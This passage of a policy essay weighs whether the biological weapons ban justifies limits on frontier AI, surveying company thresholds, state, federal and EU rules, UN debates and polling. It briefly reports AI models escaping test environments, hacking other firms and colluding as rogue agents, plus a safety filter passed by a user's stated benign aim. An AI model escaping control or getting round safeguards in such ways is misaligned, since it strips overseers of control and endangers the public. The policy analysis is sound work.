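2. AI can help people make them.
3. So states must prevent AI from giving that help.
4. So states must limit frontier AI.

Few people dispute the ban on biological weapons. Whether AI can help someone make them is an open question, and the answer depends heavily on the user, with stronger evidence for trained scientists than for beginners. If it can, a duty to prevent that help follows fairly well from the Biological Weapons Convention, because Article IV obliges states to prevent anyone on their territory from developing these weapons, whatever tools they use.

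The norm against biological weapons, which campaigners want to extend to AI, doesn't justify limits on frontier models. The norm condemns a purpose, while the limits restrict a general capability, whatever people want to do with it. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) recalls that officials working on early controls even considered restricting breweries, because their equipment can also produce biological weapons. Under the general purpose criterion, brewing is legal, and only using the vats to make weapons breaks the law. A cap on the capability of AI models would apply equally to vaccine researchers and terrorists, and to the far larger number of people who use the same models to write code or plan a holiday.

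A government could meet its duty without a limit on frontier AI. It could require filters on dangerous questions or make DNA companies screen their orders, as several bills would. Weber wants companies to restrict their most capable biological tools to trusted researchers. Such a limit could also miss the smaller design tools that biologists use.

The treaty can also be used to argue against limits on AI. Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Importing countries have long complained that exporters break this promise by refusing them licences, and CBW Events called the dispute probably the hardest issue in the current talks. Governments that resent controls on laboratory equipment may see controls on AI models the same way. In September 2026, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit,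 warned in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that China might see exclusion from American AI as a threat and also revise its view of American intentions on biological weapons.

### Why purpose may not be enough

The treaty bans only a purpose, and the best argument for frontier limits is that purpose is hard to detect. Paxton writes that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about what the user intends. Anthropic tried to infer intent in its five cases by combining technical signs, such as the kind of pathogen, with social ones, such as users hiding their location. In one case its filters let the conversation through because the user's stated aim was to weaken a virus. Paxton also mentions a Google report about a user who tried to compile a guide to developing a biological weapon. That user's purpose was apparently clear from the request, but a trained scientist's would be harder to infer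 because their requests would naturally sound like science.

Governments already limit capabilities to enforce a ban on a purpose when they can't see the purpose and a mistake could be irreversible. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same general purpose criterion as the BWC, but its drafters added lists of dangerous chemicals, inspections of ordinary factories, and a one-tonne cap on each state's holdings of the most dangerous ones, even for permitted research. Since the 1980s governments have agreed to keep the smallpox virus in only two laboratories, regardless of the intentions of scientists elsewhere.

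Applied to AI, the argument would be that if a model gives attackers substantial help and its developer can't reliably withhold that help from them, a state that has promised to prevent biological weapons has to act before the model reaches the public. The case is strongest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can't take the files back. The argument also covers training if thieves could copy a model from the company's servers, though a government might demand better security before it banned training. The wording of the BWC supports the argument a little. It requires a peaceful purpose to justify what somebody holds, so a campaigner could ask developers to justify releasing a dangerous model, much as the landmine campaigners asked armies to justify their mines.

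I think this argument is sound as far as it goes, but it supports a narrower rule than most campaigners want.

Restricting smallpox and the most toxic chemicals does little harm because they have few peaceful uses, but frontier models have many. Developers could also avoid a similar rule for AI by removing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology or by showing that their filters work. The rule would then only set a condition on releasing certain models, without limiting how capable they could become in other respects. It would allow a model that knows nothing about viruses but might escape its makers' control.

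Asilomar is a closer match for loss of control, because Berg's group feared accidents and asked everyone to stop, whatever their motives. AI researchers have noticed the parallel. The Future of Life Institute held a 2017 conference at Asilomar to draw up AI principles, and its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause listed gain-of-function research among the technologies society had already paused. But Berg was asking a fairly small number of laboratories to delay experiments, with little money at stake. The companies that received the 2023 letter carried on because they were competing for a huge market.

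### Trump's offer to verify the treaty with AI

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not mention using the ban to restrict AI.

The announcement surprised specialists because American governments had resisted verification for more than two decades. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested writing it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*. NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised diplomats to worry less about technical details and use the political opening before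 it closed.

AI could plausibly do part of the job. The Georgetown Security Studies Review described software that would, without laboratory visits, compare governments' yearly returns with public and commercial data in many languages and flag omissions and contradictions for people to follow up. But software that finds an undeclared laboratory still can't determine the laboratory's purpose, which is what counts under the general purpose criterion. Guthrie also warned that a shared system might leak secret intelligence used to train it, and that governments might not trust its conclusions if nobody can see how it reached them.

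Jean Pascal Zanders, who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, wrote in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan afterwards. He also repeated a rumour circulating in Geneva that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had pressed for the passage late in the drafting, which would explain the lack of preparation.

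American officials finally elaborated at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested AI could help governments fill in their returns, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but didn't connect it to AI. His colleagues from three other departments hardly mentioned it, and the panel sidestepped a question about how anyone would know such a system worked.

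The treaty's annual meeting was scheduled to begin that day and last three days. Russia, whose government had praised Trump's proposal, raised the same procedural objections it had made in the two previous years, and the meeting closed that afternoon without discussing anything of substance.

At the August 2026 session, American diplomats questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in a draft passage on verification, CBW Events reported. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report they had been working on for years. The draft would set up another working group to discuss possible verification measures. The last negotiating session opened on 7 December 2026 with a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported his warning that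 AI was making it easier to obtain the means of developing biological weapons, and that the treaty still offered no way to verify compliance.

### Amodei at the Security Council

The day after Trump's speech in 2025, the UN Security Council debated AI. Yoshua Bengio warned of loss of control and the malicious use of AI to make biological weapons. The United States had just offered the world an AI system to enforce one treaty, but its representative replied that it would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

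On 23 September 2026, exactly a year after Trump's offer, the Council met again at France's invitation, for the first time specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei spoke by video. In *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Amodei named two main risks: misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. He considered both serious enough for the Security Council, not only for technology or economy ministries. He asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

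Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, reported that Amodei also asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control.

On its own, the ban would change little, because the BWC already forbids making biological weapons with any tool. A new declaration might still be useful as a reminder that governments' duty to prevent these weapons extends to AI companies, and Resolution 1540 is a precedent for the Security Council imposing such duties on every state. The request to verify what models can do is more ambitious, because inspectors would be examining capability, which the BWC doesn't regulate. Starting with biology, as Amodei did before the Senate in 2023, is a sensible way to extend an existing norm to AI, as long as governments that accept the ban go on to accept the inspections.

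Other speakers supported rules for AI in general. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put a single set of global safety standards at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, cited nuclear energy as a precedent and the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a warning.

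Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. As Borenstein and Peltz reported it, he didn't dispute that biological weapons should stay illegal. The US government could hardly have done so, since in March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2025), in *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, had called the ban a "cornerstone of global peace and security". Kratsios could fully support the ban and still refuse to extend it to AI, because the treaty commits nobody to limiting a general technology.

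American refusal matters more for AI than it did for landmines. Finnemore and Sikkink argued that a norm can't achieve its aim without the support of certain "critical states". The landmine treaty could save many lives without the United States, since other countries laid and cleared most of the mines. A limit on frontier AI that doesn't bind American companies would leave out most of the companies it is meant for.

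Lewis had predicted this outcome three weeks earlier. He argued that governments negotiate arms control when they share a fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and that China and Russia showed little interest in serious talks about AI. He considered the UN too large for such talks and thought that China might use them to slow American progress. He also doubted the danger, arguing that AI doesn't make a disease any easier to aim or less likely to infect the attacker. That argument is weaker when the disease is contagious and the attacker doesn't care whom it kills. Lewis also said that nobody has used a biological weapon outside a salad bar and a subway car, which overlooks Japan's attacks on China and the anthrax letters of 2001.

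Events that week partly supported his view on the format. Within two days of Kratsios's refusal at the Security Council, Trump and Xi Jinping, meeting in Washington, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported. Neither measure restricts any model.

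## From the example to rules: company thresholds, laws and bills

Companies, American states and the European Union had already written rules covering biological attack when the US government refused, in September 2026, to extend the ban on biological weapons to AI. Some of these rules apply to developers and can limit how they train a model, what it can do or when they may release it. Some apply to users, for instance by blocking a question or closing an account. Others apply to the biology supply chain, mainly companies that make DNA to order, whether or not the buyer has used a chatbot. Only rules on developers can be frontier limits, and most of those so far require documents without restricting the model.

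Most rules mention several dangers at once, so it is hard to tell how much the biological example influenced any of them. The best evidence is a feature that only biological danger would explain, such as a requirement that DNA companies check their orders. A duty to publish a safety plan is weaker evidence because it could come from almost any worry about AI.

### Company thresholds

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after Amodei's Senate testimony. The company modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling dangerous pathogens. It set a capability threshold for each danger and promised stronger safeguards for any model that crossed one. By May 2025 the threshold for CBRN weapons was the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science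 degree, make or obtain one.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before, because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold requiring them. AI systems called classifiers monitored conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of requests about weapons, though vetted scientists could get exemptions. More than 100 security measures made the model harder to steal, including a rule that two employees had to approve access to its weights, the files that make up the trained model.

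OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, works similarly. A model rates "High" in biology if it helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI first applied the rating in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, and then to GPT-5 a month later. OpenAI too acted without definitive proof, adding monitors that check conversations about biology, suspending accounts that broke the rules, and setting up separate access for approved life scientists.

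Under the 2021 baseline, OpenAI can't excuse a model by arguing that rival chatbots already give the same help. But the company kept the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Both companies wrote their thresholds for people with some technical background, so neither definition quite fits the untrained loner in Amodei's story. Neither company has to stop training a model that crosses its threshold. The thresholds depend on what a model can do, but most of the safeguards restrict its users, and a customer who never asks about pathogens will hardly notice them. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", comes closer to a limit on training because it requires safeguards while a model is still in development. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can use laboratory equipment to carry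 out the whole process without human intervention.

Such safeguards had become routine by late 2026, and Anthropic had gone further in one respect. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company was withholding protein design and other research biology skills from general users of its most capable model. Limiting who gets a capability is a stronger safeguard than filtering particular questions. But in February Anthropic had rewritten its policy and dropped its 2023 promise to pause, alone if necessary, whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. In OpenAI's November tests, GPT-6.2 ran a simulated laboratory project by itself, which comes close to the second half of the Critical definition.

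The companies still judge the results of their own tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposal for federal rules, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even CBRN capability. More tests have been published for biology than for loss of control, but two companies could still run different tests on the same model and reach different conclusions.

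The biological example deserves most of the credit for these policies. Biological and related weapons were the first dangers to trigger the stronger safeguards at both companies, and neither company waited for an attack or a government order. Both policies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, which are the closest they have to a formal threshold for loss of control.

### Washington, 2023 to 2025

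The federal government began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023, four days before Amodei's testimony. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed, among other things, to test their systems and assess "potential biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks."

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made some of this mandatory. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any public model had used at the time, had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order named three dangers: a model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through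 means of deception or obfuscation". It also told agencies that fund research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders.

The lower threshold is the clearest sign of the biological example's influence on rules about models, since concerns about hacking or loss of control would not explain it. It also covered specialist tools that rules for large chatbots tend to miss. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a model that proposes new proteins. Training it took about ten times as much computation as the lower threshold and only about a hundredth of the general one. But the order did not limit any model, because a developer could go ahead if it reported its plans and test results.

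President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, ending its duties on AI developers, but he kept the aim of screening DNA orders. In May he signed another order, on dangerous biological research, which told officials to revise or replace the screening rules, and his July 2025 AI plan called for compulsory screening by federally funded institutions. The later American laws on frontier models didn't bring back the lower threshold for biological models.

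In April 2024, senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed a framework for what they called extreme AI risks. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Developers of the largest models would have had to notify the government before training, protect the models from theft, and obtain a licence before release. Officials would have checked the safeguards against those four threats to decide whether to grant the licence and how widely the developer could share the model.

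No other American proposal has based limits on frontier AI so directly on fear of misuse. The senators proposed licences without needing to argue that a machine might have goals of its own. Reed, Romney and colleagues introduced a similar bill in December 2024, but Congress never voted on it, and Romney retired weeks later. With no incident to point to and a new administration hostile to regulation, the senators' bipartisan list of weapons wasn't enough to get the bill passed.

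### California's definition of catastrophe

California first tried to restrict AI models, then settled for making companies disclose more. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 passed the legislature in August 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the one-sentence statement on extinction, was one of the bill's official sponsors. In the bill's findings, legislators warned that AI might help people create "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons".

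The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down completely, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The first kind of critical harm was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". The others included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

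Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used them. The first objection has some force for biology, because some biological design tools are small models. Most of the industry had lobbied against the bill, which probably mattered at least as much to the veto as his stated objections.

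Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise him. Their June 2025 report found that evidence had grown both for loss of control and for models helping novices with CBRN weapons. The report relied partly on AI companies' accounts of their own biology tests. Wiener used its recommendations in a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The company thresholds therefore influenced a law through the test results that companies published with their models.

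SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
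- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The law therefore covers loss of control in one clause and biology, chemistry and nuclear physics together in another. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It doesn't set a standard for the plan, so a company may lawfully release a dangerous model if it has honestly described how it manages the danger.

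New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a CBRN weapon or through a model committing crimes with "no meaningful human intervention". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

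Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will start in 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

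In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic believed AI might one day produce biological weapons or misbehave by itself, but that nobody knew what form either risk would take or how best to test for it. He feared that detailed rules would miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws. In his 2023 testimony, though, he had asked Congress to require models to pass safety tests before release. The states adopted reporting requirements but did not require models to pass such tests.

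### Europe's four risks

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

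Signatories must assess four risks for every such model: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. The CBRN category covers accidents as well as attacks, whereas most American rules leave out accidents. Loss of control means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Developers must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and must not release a model that exceeds those limits.

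Of the rules in force, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest to a binding limit on frontier models, although each developer sets its own threshold. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Concern about biological weapons influenced the code, but no more than concern about loss of control did. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about both, was one of the experts who led the drafting.

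### The June 2026 letter on DNA orders

In early June 2026 the heads of rival AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress for a law. Hart (2026), in *AI leaders call for tougher protections against AI-aided bioweapons*, listed Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta among the signatories. Scientists, security experts and executives of the DNA companies Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, reportedly organised the letter.

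The signers wanted Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA check orders for dangerous sequences and keep detailed records, so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the first check. Many large sellers already screen orders, but no law requires it. A bill before Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would cover most of this. It would require sellers to check customers as well as orders, according to Williams (2026) in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*. OpenAI endorsed biosecurity bills in September.

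Synthesis screening is a sensible answer to the misuse scenario because it works against attackers whatever model they used, even an open-weight one with its safeguards removed. It also costs AI companies nothing, and a DNA seller that already pays for screening gains from a law that makes its cheaper competitors do the same. The letter's signers called their agreement rare, but the burden they agreed on falls mainly on others.

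The biological example clearly helped recruit these signers. It contributed less to the policy itself, which biosecurity specialists already wanted. The new support hasn't been enough so far. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wrote in October that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January.

Screening is only part of what specialists want. Owens described an August 2026 RAND report with nine measures, from controls on biological tools and materials to better detection of misuse and public health preparation that might deter attackers. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told her that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". Guerra was most worried about open-source biological tools and data, and suggested giving legitimate scientists tiered access. Such a system would restrict users and parts of the supply chain, and capping the size of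 chatbots would do little to support it.

### The White House Accord and Panjabi's triggers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

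*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks it, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

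The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei calls it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treats it as proof that the companies have accepted responsibility. The White House has since added some pressure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

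Panjabi complained that nobody had agreed when a risk becomes serious enough to act on. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), he describes a night in 2023 when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of a possible pandemic. They checked records from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases, and did not brief the president. The agreed trigger kept them from ignoring a real emergency or raising a false alarm.

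He wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and proposes three triggers, each with an action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA company, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
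| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA companies, remote-controlled laboratories and makers of desktop DNA printers |

These are better signs than "AI answered a dangerous question", because each concerns the step from getting information to doing laboratory work, where the evidence of uplift is weakest. But the actions are weaker than the one in Panjabi's own bird flu example, which would have committed the government to spending billions of dollars on vaccines within days. They are mostly precautions that a government would need beforehand, since nobody can spot an AI-generated order without a way to trace it. None of them would stop a company from releasing a model, so Panjabi's plan leaves open what should happen to a model that has set off a trigger.

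### Three bills before Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues find the same basic design in each. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. All three would let states keep stronger laws.

The FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the least prescriptive of the bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. It grew out of a bipartisan draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released around the start of summer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) calls that period "an unusually active few weeks" for AI safety policy. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

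The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion and most of its wording, with two changes. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available", which makes something close to uplift part of the legal test. Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California requires death or injury. The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data for general use, so a tool that only designs proteins would fall outside it.

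Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Romney and Reed had wanted.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is still a discussion draft, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This power comes closer than anything else before Congress to what campaigners mean by frontier limits, because it would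 apply to development as well as release.

The bill's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would start only after 18 months. Any of the three bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What else explains the rules of 2026

The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not mention biological weapons in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs complained that AI developers regulate themselves even though their models have escaped from tests and hacked into other firms. Beyer cited recent AI incidents and warnings from experts.

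Schiff made a similar case in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), where he described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as "science fiction come to life". Three years earlier, Blumenthal had also compared something his constituents imagined to science fiction.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office justified his and Nathaniel Moran's bill requiring a kill switch by citing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The office also said that the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. If so, the government's most forceful action against a frontier model was motivated by fear of cyberattacks. Rep. Whitesides's office described a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to a July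 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development.

The administration had also been talking about hacking. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes Trump's June order on AI as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Basu called the September accord Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, and Mascellino linked its clause on hacking to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Biosecurity appears only as one word in a list of risks to monitor.

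Amodei did the most to put biological risk before Congress, but he credits cyber risk, which he had ranked alongside it, with changing minds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he writes that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had made the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable", while biological risks "may soon follow". He now wants compulsory outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants the government to have the power to block models that fail.

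That fits what Keck and Sikkink found about campaigns, since the hacking had happened and companies could name the systems their models broke into. No comparable biological event has occurred. But politicians choose the reasons they give in public, and a recent break-in works better in a press release than a forecast does. Schiff also wrote that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years, so the incidents may have given him an occasion for a bill he already wanted.

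In September 2025, months before the hacking incidents, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the 2023 hearing, introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced systems to Energy Department tests before deploying them. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would look for incidents including loss of control, "scheming behavior", weaponisation by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. Amodei's extrapolation may have helped to convince the senators that tests were urgent, but the bill also covers the rogue systems that Bengio and Russell feared. According to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, in the same week as the online panic about extinction.

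Some supporters gave commercial reasons. Scott Franklin, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act for covering only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and sparing startups. Scott Peters, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". A member of Congress could support the bill for either reason without worrying much about a pandemic.

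The biological example influenced the 2026 bills most clearly in their wording. When the hacking incidents gave Congress a reason to act, the drafters of the FRONTIER Act already had a definition of catastrophe from California, where evidence about AI helping novices make weapons had counted in the debate. The example probably had less influence on the powers in these bills. Tests, audits and a power to block models would suit a model with hacking skills as well as one with expertise in virology, and limits on the growth of capabilities follow more naturally from fear of AI that improves itself. The case for the example's influence is strongest for company safeguards, the revoked threshold for biological models and the campaign for DNA screening.

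| Rule | What it restricts | Does it name loss of control? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | Release of the model without filters and security; in practice mostly users | Indirectly, through thresholds for automated AI research | In use |
| OpenAI's "High" rating in biology, 2025 | Release of the model without safeguards; in practice mostly users | Indirectly, through a category for AI self-improvement | In use |
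| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Reports on training and tests; DNA purchases with federal money | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| Romney–Reed framework, 2024 | Training and release of the model, through notices and licences | No | Never passed |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Training and release of the model | Yes, as crimes by a model with limited oversight | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, with similar laws in New York and Illinois | Developers' disclosure; outside audits in Illinois | Yes, in the California wording | California's in force; the others start in January 2027 |
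| EU code of practice, 2025 | Release of models above a risk level that the developer sets | Yes | In use |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, 2026 | DNA supply chain | No | Before Congress |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Developers' monitoring and audits | Not by name; covers alignment and unintended hacking | Voluntary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Deployment of the model without federal tests | Yes | Before Congress |
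| FRONTIER Act | Release of the model, through outside assessments and a power to block | Yes, in the July text | Before Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Release of the model, through licences | Central to its sponsor's case | Before Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, internal use and release | Covered through human oversight and liability for unintended actions | Discussion draft |

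## Does the biological example persuade the public?

Legislators can write a rule that few voters have asked for, but it will have few defenders when an industry lobbies against it, so campaigners also want to persuade the public. A warning may convince people that the danger is real, lead them to support rules against it, or make them care enough to sign a petition, write to a representative or change their vote. Polls on AI show high levels of belief and support but very little action. Researchers have rarely separated the biological example from other warnings, so its own effect on belief, support or action is hard to establish.

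### What people already believe

Many Americans fear a biological attack even when AI isn't mentioned. The Daily Signal reported that in a March 2026 survey, 800 registered voters worried more about terrorism, nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and bioterrorism than about Russia, China and border security. The survey came from Defend Forgotten America, a group that campaigns for rural and small-town America and had an interest in the result.

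Warnings about AI-assisted pandemics only have to add AI to a danger people already recognize, and people seem willing to accept that AI could play a part. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked Americans whether they worried more about humans who use AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents, and 52% chose the humans while 33% chose the agents. This fits the campaigners' hunch that misuse is easier to believe in than loss of control, although respondents could have been thinking of swindlers or hostile governments as easily as bioterrorists.

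Many people also worry about loss of control. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about models harming people on their own.

Voters worry about misuse more than AI researchers do. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters to rate 18 dangers for likelihood and damage. Voters gave higher ratings overall, especially for the damage from misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters were reacting to an emotive subject. The experts had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and only 120 of the 8,000 people invited took part,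 so their ratings are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with biology.

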